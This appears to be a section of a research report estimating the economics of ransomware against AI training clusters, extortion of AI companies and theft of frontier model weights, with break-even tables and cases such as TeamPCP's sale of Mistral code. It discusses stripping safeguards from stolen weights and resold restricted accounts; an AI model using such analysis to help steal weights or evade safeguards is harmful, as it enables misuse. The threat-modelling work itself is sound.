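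Victims of the first JADEPUFFER campaign could not have recovered their data, but the new locker lets its operator keep the decryption key. The ransom note contains an email address but no price, so the operator can find out who the victim is before naming a figure. The operator also threatens to delete the key after seven days, which makes the risk of refusing to pay more believable.

The locker cannot send files out. Clark found no leak site and reports no payment. Part of the evidence from the first campaign was the attacker's reaction to text that someone had planted on the system, so the server may have been a decoy whose owner did not need the files back.

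### A halted training run

Mining on a training cluster would earn little, but stopping the cluster could cost its owner a great deal. As an illustration, suppose an intruder halts a training run on 100,000 GPUs, each worth $2 an hour, and the cluster stands idle for ten days:

100,000 × $2 × 24 × 10 = $48 million

The company would not pay $48 million, because a key wouldn't recover the ten lost days. Whether or not it pays, it has to find out how the intruder got in and make sure thousands of machines are clean before it restarts. The key can restore only the work done since the newest checkpoint the intruder couldn't reach, and each day of that work cost $4.8 million.

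| Newest copy out of the intruder's reach | Cost of redoing the work | Most it makes sense to pay, at a 90% chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One hour old | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| One day old | $4.8 million | $4.3 million |
| One week old | $33.6 million | $30.2 million |
| None, 60 days into the run | $288 million | $259 million |

Developers save checkpoints often because hardware in a cluster of this size keeps failing. But they usually save them where the cluster can write to them, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to lock or delete them there. A copy limits the ransom only if nobody can change it from the cluster. Storing a ten-terabyte checkpoint costs a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices, so a daily offline copy is cheap protection.

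Such a copy could decide whether the attack is worth attempting. The break-in from earlier examples has a 5% chance of success and costs $15,000 if AI agents do most of the work. If the company has a copy one day old, the gang's best demand is about $2.2 million. At the 11% payment rate for Dutch victims with full backups, the gang can expect about $12,000, less than the attack costs. If the intruder has destroyed every copy after 60 days, the best demand is about $130 million. At the 58% rate for victims whose backups had failed, the expected income is $3.8 million. The real figure would be lower, since few companies would hand over $130 million, but the gang could accept a small fraction of that and still make a good profit.

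Offline copies don't prevent several other losses. If the intruder had been inside for three weeks, the company might not trust any checkpoint from that period, and redoing the work would cost about $100 million. The gang can't credibly charge for an assurance that it changed nothing, because the company would have to take its word. Some gangs do offer victims a report on how they got in, for a fee. An honest report that shortened the clean-up by a day would be worth $4.8 million to this company, though it would have good reason to check the whole report.

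An attack on the machines that serve customers could cost more than an attack on training. A developer selling $10 billion of access a year takes in about $27 million a day. But the finished weights are stored in many data centres, so to keep the service down for long, a gang would have to lock all of them or break something they all depend on. Otherwise, the company could usually reload the weights within hours.

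Smaller companies would probably lose the most, relative to their size, to ransomware that encrypts files, because they may keep their only copy of a model next to the data that produced it. A frontier developer with good offline copies has more to fear from the disclosure of stolen files.

### Code, customer data and models

Criminals have already threatened to leak data from several AI companies. In May 2026 TeamPCP, the gang behind the LiteLLM theft, offered to sell about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for $25,000, after getting in through a poisoned software package. The repositories, about five gigabytes in total, supposedly included code for training, testing and delivering models. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the gang said it would sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to publish everything for free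 if nobody bought it within a week. Mistral confirmed that the criminals had got into a code management system and briefly contaminated some of its software packages. It said the affected data was not part of its core code, and that its hosted services, user data and research systems were safe.

On 17 September someone posted a listing titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" on a criminal forum. Mistral denied any intrusion, Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*. Amir (2026) writes in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code on sale looked a lot like the May leak. If it was the same code, anyone who had paid in May for the only copy, including Mistral, would have wasted the money. No payment by Mistral or anyone else is publicly known.

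Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack, had moved promptly to contain the breach and hired outside investigators. It did not answer questions about the gang's claims. The size of any ransom demand and the outcome are not public.

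The case may also be an example of TeamPCP passing stolen access to extortionists. The gang had said publicly that it wanted such partners, and researchers at Wiz thought it had begun working with Lapsus$. The link is likely but unproven, because nobody has shown how Lapsus$ got Mercor's data.

A company like Mercor may have more to lose from disclosure than a developer of the same size, because some of its secrets belong to its customers. According to unconfirmed reports, the data stolen from Mercor included customers' datasets and details of their unannounced projects. Losing one large customer over a leak could cost far more than replacing the files. But customers would want to know about the theft whether or not Mercor paid, which makes the criminals' silence less valuable to the company.

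In March 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, still considered attacks such as model theft rare compared with basic security failures, according to its report *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Between April and June it worked on several extortion cases in which thieves had taken companies' own models, source code and prompts. SiliconANGLE reports that the victims were technology, healthcare and media companies in North America and Europe. One was the healthcare organisation mentioned earlier. Mandiant has not said what the gangs demanded or whether anyone paid.

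The thieves may not have been targeting models. Extortionists often copy whatever they find, and by 2026 many companies' files included models. In the healthcare case, the stolen drug research may well have been worth more than the model, because a rival could use the research directly, while a model trained for one organisation may be of little use to another.

### Why Mistral's code was so cheap

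TeamPCP asked for $25,000, which is about $55 per repository and a sixth of the median ransom among Coveware's clients. The simplest explanation is that the code wasn't important, as Mistral said. Even if it included training code, few buyers could have used it, and they would have risked prosecution. Mistral also gives away the weights of many of its models, so a rival can study those without buying stolen code.

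A buyer also could not know whether the sale was exclusive. Suppose the code would be worth $250,000 to a rival if no one else had it, and nothing once others did. If the rival thinks there is a one in ten chance that the gang will keep its word, the code is worth $25,000 to it. Similarly, if paying $25,000 would have cut the chance of publication by ten percentage points, Mistral should have paid only if a leak would have cost it more than $250,000. It also had to consider that other gangs might hear that it pays.

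TeamPCP may not have wanted to spend time on one victim. It had poisoned a very widely downloaded package and had many other stolen credentials to use before their owners cancelled them. The offer resembles the low, fixed demands that Meurs and colleagues found in less targeted attacks, which victims seldom paid. Gangs that demanded a lot and then offered a discount got paid more often, mainly because they used that approach on victims who had more to lose and were willing to talk. In 237 published negotiations, no victim paid when the two sides exchanged ten messages or fewer, while about 45% paid after more than 100 messages. A forum post with a one-week deadline is a poor way to get a large ransom from a company, whatever the goods are worth.

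The price is weak evidence of what a developer would pay for its most important secrets, because TeamPCP did not claim to have Mistral's weights. Mistral is also not a typical frontier developer, since it publishes the weights of many of its models.

### Paying to keep weights secret

A developer that sells access to a closed model would lose more from publication. Suppose a leak of its weights would cost it $200 million in sales, and the gang is certain to publish if it isn't paid. If paying lowers the chance of a leak only to 75%, the gang will probably still publish, but the developer avoids an expected loss of $50 million. That is about 27 times the average ransom among Coveware clients that paid in the second quarter of 2026.

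Weights also lose value quickly, unlike medical records or private messages. If a better model will be out in six months, a gang that keeps quiet until then has delivered most of what the company paid for. The company might only need to believe that the gang will wait, not that it will delete its copy. On these numbers the victim could be a better customer than any outside buyer, and the first view would have to rely on the break-in being difficult after all.

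An AI company might pay less than $50 million because the gang could still secretly sell the weights or demand more money every month. A developer that feared misuse of its model would also have to tell the authorities, who would press it not to pay. Payment could be illegal if the thieves were under sanctions, as a North Korean group would be. The British government has proposed banning operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms. A similar rule for AI developers would remove most of the motive for this kind of theft, provided that gangs believed companies would obey it.

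No frontier developer is publicly known to have paid a ransom for weights or a halted training run, but this is weak evidence about whether one would. According to estimates Meurs and colleagues cite, a large Dutch company has about a 1.3% chance of suffering a ransomware attack in a year. If ten frontier developers each faced the same risk, the chance of at least one attack in a year would be 12%, and the chance that one of them paid would be only about 3% at the Dutch payment rate. Developers probably attract more attackers than an average large company but also have better defences, so the real figure could be higher or lower. If a gang showed a developer part of its own weights and demanded tens of millions of dollars, the outcome would be much better evidence of whether developers pay than the sale of Mistral's code, especially if investigators could later trace any payment.

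## Whether a criminal could turn stolen frontier weights into money

A thief with a frontier model's weights could sell them, run a paid service on them, use them for other crimes or demand a ransom from the developer. The proceeds would have to cover the failed break-ins as well as the successful one. At the 5% chance of success assumed in earlier examples, each successful theft takes 20 attempts on average. If AI agents do most of the work and an attempt costs $15,000, that comes to $300,000. The size of the files is another obstacle, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression can reduce it.

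The thief also risks prison. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reports that on 26 August Australian police, working with the FBI, arrested two Australians aged 21 and 23 as alleged core members of TeamPCP. Suppose a successful thief faces a 20% chance of eight years in prison and could otherwise earn $60,000 a year. The expected loss of earnings, by Becker's method, is $96,000 before counting lost freedom, so the proceeds have to reach $396,000. A TeamPCP member called "T" seems to have reasoned similarly. He told Yalon, in *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, that his "risk-reward ratio" meant he would soon have to stop.

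The table shows how much money thieves must have left after paying launderers, and how likely they must be to find a buyer, for a sale to be worthwhile. The $1 million is RAND's upper limit for a well-known criminal group.

| Cost of each attempt | Proceeds needed from a successful theft | Chance of a sale needed at $2 million | Chance of a sale needed at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $396,000 | 20% | 4% |
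| $150,000 | about $3.1 million | never pays | 31% |
| $1 million | about $20.1 million | never pays | never pays |

### Selling to a buyer who can't check the goods

In a 2009 Microsoft Research paper, *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio asked why stolen goods were so cheap in online chat markets. Sellers there wanted $0.50 to $12 for a credit card number, even when the card gave access to several thousand dollars. Herley and Florêncio blamed "rippers", who took buyers' money and delivered nothing. Buyers couldn't tell rippers from honest sellers, so they offered everyone less.

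The economist George Akerlof had shown that this can stop trade altogether. Suppose the quality q of the goods is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sellers will accept any price above q, and buyers would pay up to 1.5q if they could see the quality. At a price p, only goods with a quality below p are for sale, so their average quality is p/2. Buyers will then pay only 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than p. Nothing sells at any price, even though every item is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

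Herley and Florêncio used card prices to estimate how common rippers might be. If a card sells for $3.50, a genuine card yields $35 in fraud, and buyers want to double their money, then 35(1 − q) = 7, where q is now the share of rippers. This gives q = 0.8. On the same assumptions, a buyer who would gain $10 million from genuine frontier weights would pay at most $1 million for weights that have an 80% chance of being fake. At that price, the thief needs a 40% chance of a sale to cover the cost of even the cheapest break-in.

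Stolen weights are harder for a buyer to sample than stolen card numbers. A small piece of a model doesn't run, so the buyer can't test it, and a buyer who already has the whole model has no reason to pay. The seller could let the buyer query the model, but a fraudster with only a stolen login could do the same, and the buyer couldn't tell the difference from the answers. An escrow agent could hold both the money and the files. That worked in the market Allodi studied, where exploits cost no more than $8,000, but an agent holding millions of dollars and a frontier model would be tempted to keep both.

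A gang can partly solve the problem with its reputation. The chat markets gave buyers little protection, because an exposed ripper could return under another name. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reports that the gang's listing offered no samples or technical proof, and told buyers to verify the seller's identity by checking notes left in earlier attacks and the gang's past forum activity. But police can also use such a record to investigate the gang.

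The same gang's sale of GitHub code provides the nearest thing to a market price. In May 2026 the gang listed about 4,000 code repositories belonging to GitHub for no less than $50,000, The Hacker News (2026) reported. The gang said its best offer by the time of Yalon's interview was $95,000. That is less than a quarter of the $396,000 a weight thief would need, even though GitHub's code should interest anyone who looks for flaws in widely used software. The price may be low because the gang wanted money quickly and didn't negotiate with GitHub. Weights should also fetch more than code, since they give the buyer a working product.

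### Buyers who resell and buyers who investigate

Someone who buys a stolen bank login needs to be the only buyer, because another could empty the account first. Herley and Florêncio point out that nothing stops a seller from selling the same login many times. Exclusivity matters less to an intelligence agency that wants to use stolen weights, but a company that wants an advantage over its rivals would pay much less for a model those rivals might also have. Each buyer can also resell the files and undercut the thief, as may have happened with Mistral's code.

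A prospective buyer might be an investigator. The chat markets let anyone join, so Herley and Florêncio thought the police could easily pose as customers and trace the payments. A frontier developer that learned its weights were on sale would have a strong reason to help the police. If one buyer in three is an investigator, a thief who approaches three buyers has about a 70% chance of approaching at least one investigator. Developers can also hide identifying marks in their weights. Brown and colleagues found this a cheap and effective way to trace a stolen copy.

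People who deal repeatedly with partners they trust avoid most of these problems. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected organised gangs to take most of the profits, leaving the open markets with goods that are "easy to acquire, but hard to monetize". T praised Lapsus$, one of TeamPCP's partners, as very reliable. If anyone does buy frontier weights, they will probably buy from someone they already know, which favours a contractor such as i-Soon over a ransomware gang.

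### Running a paid service on stolen weights

Instead of selling the weights, the thief could charge customers to use the model. Frontier developers don't publish the size of their models, so the cost of running one can only be estimated. A model with 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, would fill 2 terabytes if each parameter took up one byte. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could just hold the weights, with no room left for customers' conversations. H100 servers usually have eight GPUs, so a reasonable minimum is four servers, or 32 GPUs.

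The table uses a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. That is about twice what owners receive on the rental marketplace mentioned earlier, but well below the $3 to $4 that cloud companies charge for the older A100.

| Parameters | Weights | H100s needed | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 16 | $23,040 |
| 2 trillion | 2 terabytes | 32 | $46,080 |
| 5 trillion | 5 terabytes | 80 | $115,200 |

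The first row is about the size of Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025.

A criminal who only wants to use a frontier model would be foolish to pay this, since unlimited stolen access costs about $60 a month. A service running the 2-trillion-parameter model would need 768 customers at that price to cover its rent. With 900 customers, about as many as Poison Claude had, it would take in $54,000 a month and keep $7,920 after rent. Earning $396,000 would take 50 months, and by then the model would be badly out of date. A reseller of stolen keys doesn't pay for GPUs and can offer each new model as soon as it comes out.

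Customers also couldn't be sure that they were getting the stolen model. In December 2026, the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University published a study that found sellers offering ordinary language models as "hacker AI" for $60 to $700. According to Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026), the researchers examined leaked source code from one such service, which had more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid. They found an open-weight Mistral model instructed to pretend that it had no restrictions. It based its answers on public cybersecurity articles, and the advertised automatic port scanning and polymorphic viruses didn't exist.

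If the 200 customers each paid $60, the service would take in $12,000 a month. That is about a quarter of the rent for the 2-trillion-parameter model, but a small open-weight model can run on one GPU for $1,440 a month. A criminal selling access to real frontier weights would therefore be competing against fakes that cost far less to run. The study covers only one such service, and Positive Technologies sells security products, but the study draws on leaked code, which is better evidence than an advertisement.

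Other uncensored services are cheap too. ReliaQuest found a product sold under the name of the older WormGPT for $15 or $50 a month. Not all of these services are useless, since the security company Sophos found that one subscription service, Luciferus, could write malware (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*).

A thief could avoid renting servers by running the model on hijacked ones, as UNC6508 is suspected of doing with open-weight models. IT之家 reported that Google's John Hultquist thinks this is a good time for such intruders, because a company that has just adopted AI may consider a sudden rise in computing use normal. However, few victims have 32 suitable GPUs that are linked together and mostly idle. Discovery is also a greater risk for the thief than for a cryptocurrency miner, who would lose only one server's income. Investigators may obtain a copy of the weights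 from the victim's server, and the developer would then learn of the theft.

### Using the model for other crimes

A gang could keep the weights secret and use the model for its own hacking, fraud or extortion. It would not have to find customers or convince them that the model was real. The gain from the theft would depend on how much more the gang could earn with the stolen model than with a free open-weight one.

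Plenty of free models will help criminals. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said in November that open-weight models were becoming "almost as good as frontier models". He sells protection against attackers who use them, but the Russian study gives his claim some support, since it estimated that open-weight models catch up with closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months.

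Stolen weights would therefore give a gang a temporary lead. If the lead lasts nine months, the middle of that range, the gang has to make $44,000 a month after GPU rent to reach $396,000. With rent of $46,080 a month, the stolen model would have to bring in about $90,000 a month more than a free one. That is one additional ransom of $150,000, the median among Coveware's paying clients, every seven weeks. A large gang might manage it, but a better model doesn't make victims more willing to pay.

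The lag may understate the frontier models' advantage. The best systems already solve 93% to 100% of the tasks in Cybench, a common test of hacking skills, and 91% to 97% of those in CyberGym, another such test. When nearly every strong model solves almost all the tasks, the tests can't measure how much the models differ on harder work.

A gang can also rent a frontier model through a stolen account, but the developer's safeguards still apply. On one forum that ReliaQuest studied, a user complained that "even the smartest model is useless for our purposes" if its restrictions can't be bypassed. Having the weights would let a gang bypass them.

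### Asking the developer for a ransom

A ransom avoids the difficulties of a sale, because the thief doesn't have to find a buyer and can prove the theft with a sample of what the developer already has. In the earlier example, a developer facing $200 million in lost sales could reasonably have paid up to $50 million. At that price, a 0.8% chance of payment would cover the $396,000. The police would probably know about the theft from the start, which makes an arrest more likely. Raising the chance of prison from 20% to 50% would add $144,000 to the expected penalty, but the thief would still need only a 1.1% chance of payment. If the developer would pay no more than $5 million, the thief would then need an 11% chance, about the share of Dutch victims with full backups who paid.

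Ransom is therefore the most promising of the four uses, but only if developers would pay someone who can't prove that the stolen copy has been deleted.

### Models that developers hold back

Weights are worth more when nothing comparable is for sale. Some developers limit access to abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it described as the same underlying model. Anyone can buy access to Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

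The model underlying the restricted version is also sold to the public with safeguards, so a thief would not need to steal the restricted version. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, so they wouldn't come with the stolen weights, and whoever holds the weights can try to remove the rest. A public model's weights can therefore be as dangerous as a restricted model's.

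Criminals who look for software flaws could gain a lot. A good exploit can sell for a few hundred thousand dollars, as one used by Cl0p reportedly did. If an unrestricted model found a gang one exploit worth $300,000 each month that its other tools would have missed, the gang would make about $254,000 a month after rent and recover the cost of the theft in under two months. That income might not last, because approved defenders have the same abilities and may find and fix the flaws first.

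Criminals who want AI with fewer restrictions already pay for accounts. ReliaQuest describes a seller offering accounts that AI companies reserve for verified security teams. The seller raised prices from $140 to $600, citing high demand, and one forum user claimed to have paid $500 for such an account. ReliaQuest couldn't confirm that the accounts were real. Real ones would give buyers much of what the weights would, at a tiny fraction of the cost, until the AI company closed them.

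Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An ordinary criminal would have little to gain from selling that kind of help, because few people would pay for it, many of them would be poor, and selling to them would attract far more attention from the police than selling to a spammer. But one buyer, or a copy that leaks for free, could be enough to cause harm even if the thief makes no profit.

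### What happened after earlier leaks

Three well-known models have leaked, and none of the leakers is known to have made money. In October 2022 an intruder broke into NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and anime-style pictures, and its image model soon appeared on file-sharing networks. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the files for anyone to download. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked an old model.

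Only the Mistral leaker's motive is clear, and it wasn't money. Whoever posted the other two models also gave them away, which a thief who wanted to sell them wouldn't do. Only NovelAI's model is known to have leaked through a break-in. The Mistral leaker worked for a customer that had a copy, and LLaMA probably leaked through one of the people Meta had approved. For leakers who already had access, the cost of the attack in the profit formula was close to zero.

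Hobbyists and small developers benefited most from the NovelAI and LLaMA leaks. They adapted the files into many free models, which businesses could build on without paying for the original training. Both companies seem to have recovered. Meta let most companies use the next version of LLaMA commercially, and NovelAI released an improved model with a newer design in November 2023, according to *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an anonymous user guide.

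People who take other AI secrets also sometimes give them away. A hacker who broke into Suno, an AI music company, passed data about its training material to journalists, according to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*. Anthropic itself accidentally released 500,000 lines of code from its programming tool Claude Code through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).

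A similar leak would ruin a thief's sale, and any partner or customer with the files could cause one. But the three leaked models were much less valuable than today's frontier models, and a company or state that paid millions for weights would have good reason to keep them secret.

### What each view predicts

If criminals keep using the methods that already make them money, they will steal weights mostly by accident, while copying everything they can from a company's servers. They will then threaten to publish the model along with the customer files. Lyne and MacColl's argument also implies that most forum offers of frontier weights will be frauds, and that criminals who want a better model will keep buying stolen accounts.

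If Carlini and colleagues are right, there should be more attempts, and more of them by small groups. Cheaper labour should first make it worthwhile to attack developers with weak security, whose models are worth less but also cost less to steal. In the table at the start of this section, cutting the cost of an attempt from $150,000 to $15,000 lowers the required chance of a sale to a $10 million buyer from 31% to 4%. If AI agents have become that cheap and capable and gangs still don't try to steal weights, the obstacle is probably finding a buyer.

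If rich buyers are going to cause thefts of model weights, the deals would be private. The public would most likely learn of one through an indictment, a defector, or a developer's hidden mark in somebody else's model. Criminals would also offer employees of AI companies far more money than they offer insiders elsewhere, because their customers could afford it. Rich buyers would look like a less likely cause of theft if several years passed with no sign of a purchase while foreign companies kept copying American models through distillation.

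Forum listings alone can't show whether a criminal could make money from stolen frontier weights. Herley and Florêncio noted that none of the studies they reviewed had observed a completed sale, although some had added up asking prices to estimate the size of the market. An offer of frontier weights at $5 million would not prove that the seller had them or that anyone would buy them.

### Changes that would raise the risk

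Each change below would improve at least one of the four uses. The calculations use the cheapest break-in and the 2-trillion-parameter model, and the second row also gives the result for the $150,000 break-in.

| Change | Position in late 2026 | Effect on the thief's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models fall further behind | 5 to 13 months behind on hacking tasks | With a two-year lead, a gang would need about $63,000 a month in extra income instead of $90,000 |
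| A buyer for frontier weights becomes known | None publicly known | At $10 million, a 4% to 31% chance of a sale is enough |
| A developer pays a ransom for weights | None publicly known | At $50 million, a 0.8% chance of payment is enough |
| Frontier models become easier to host | 32 GPUs, about $46,000 a month | With 8 GPUs, 192 customers at $60 would pay the rent |

A payment from a developer to a thief would probably change criminals' behaviour the most, because others could copy the method without having to find a buyer. It might also stay secret, since both would want that. Easier hosting should be visible, because anyone can measure published open-weight models, and one with frontier abilities that ran on eight GPUs would attract attention. But if a free model had those abilities, the stolen one would lose most of its value, so cheaper hosting raises the risk only when it applies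 to closed models and not to open ones.

Prices for accounts with fewer restrictions are easier to track. If they rose from hundreds of dollars to many thousands while open-weight models fell behind, that would be a sign that criminals wanted abilities they couldn't download or rent cheaply. Better identity checks by AI companies could also raise prices by reducing the supply of accounts, and some of the unmet demand might then shift to the weights.
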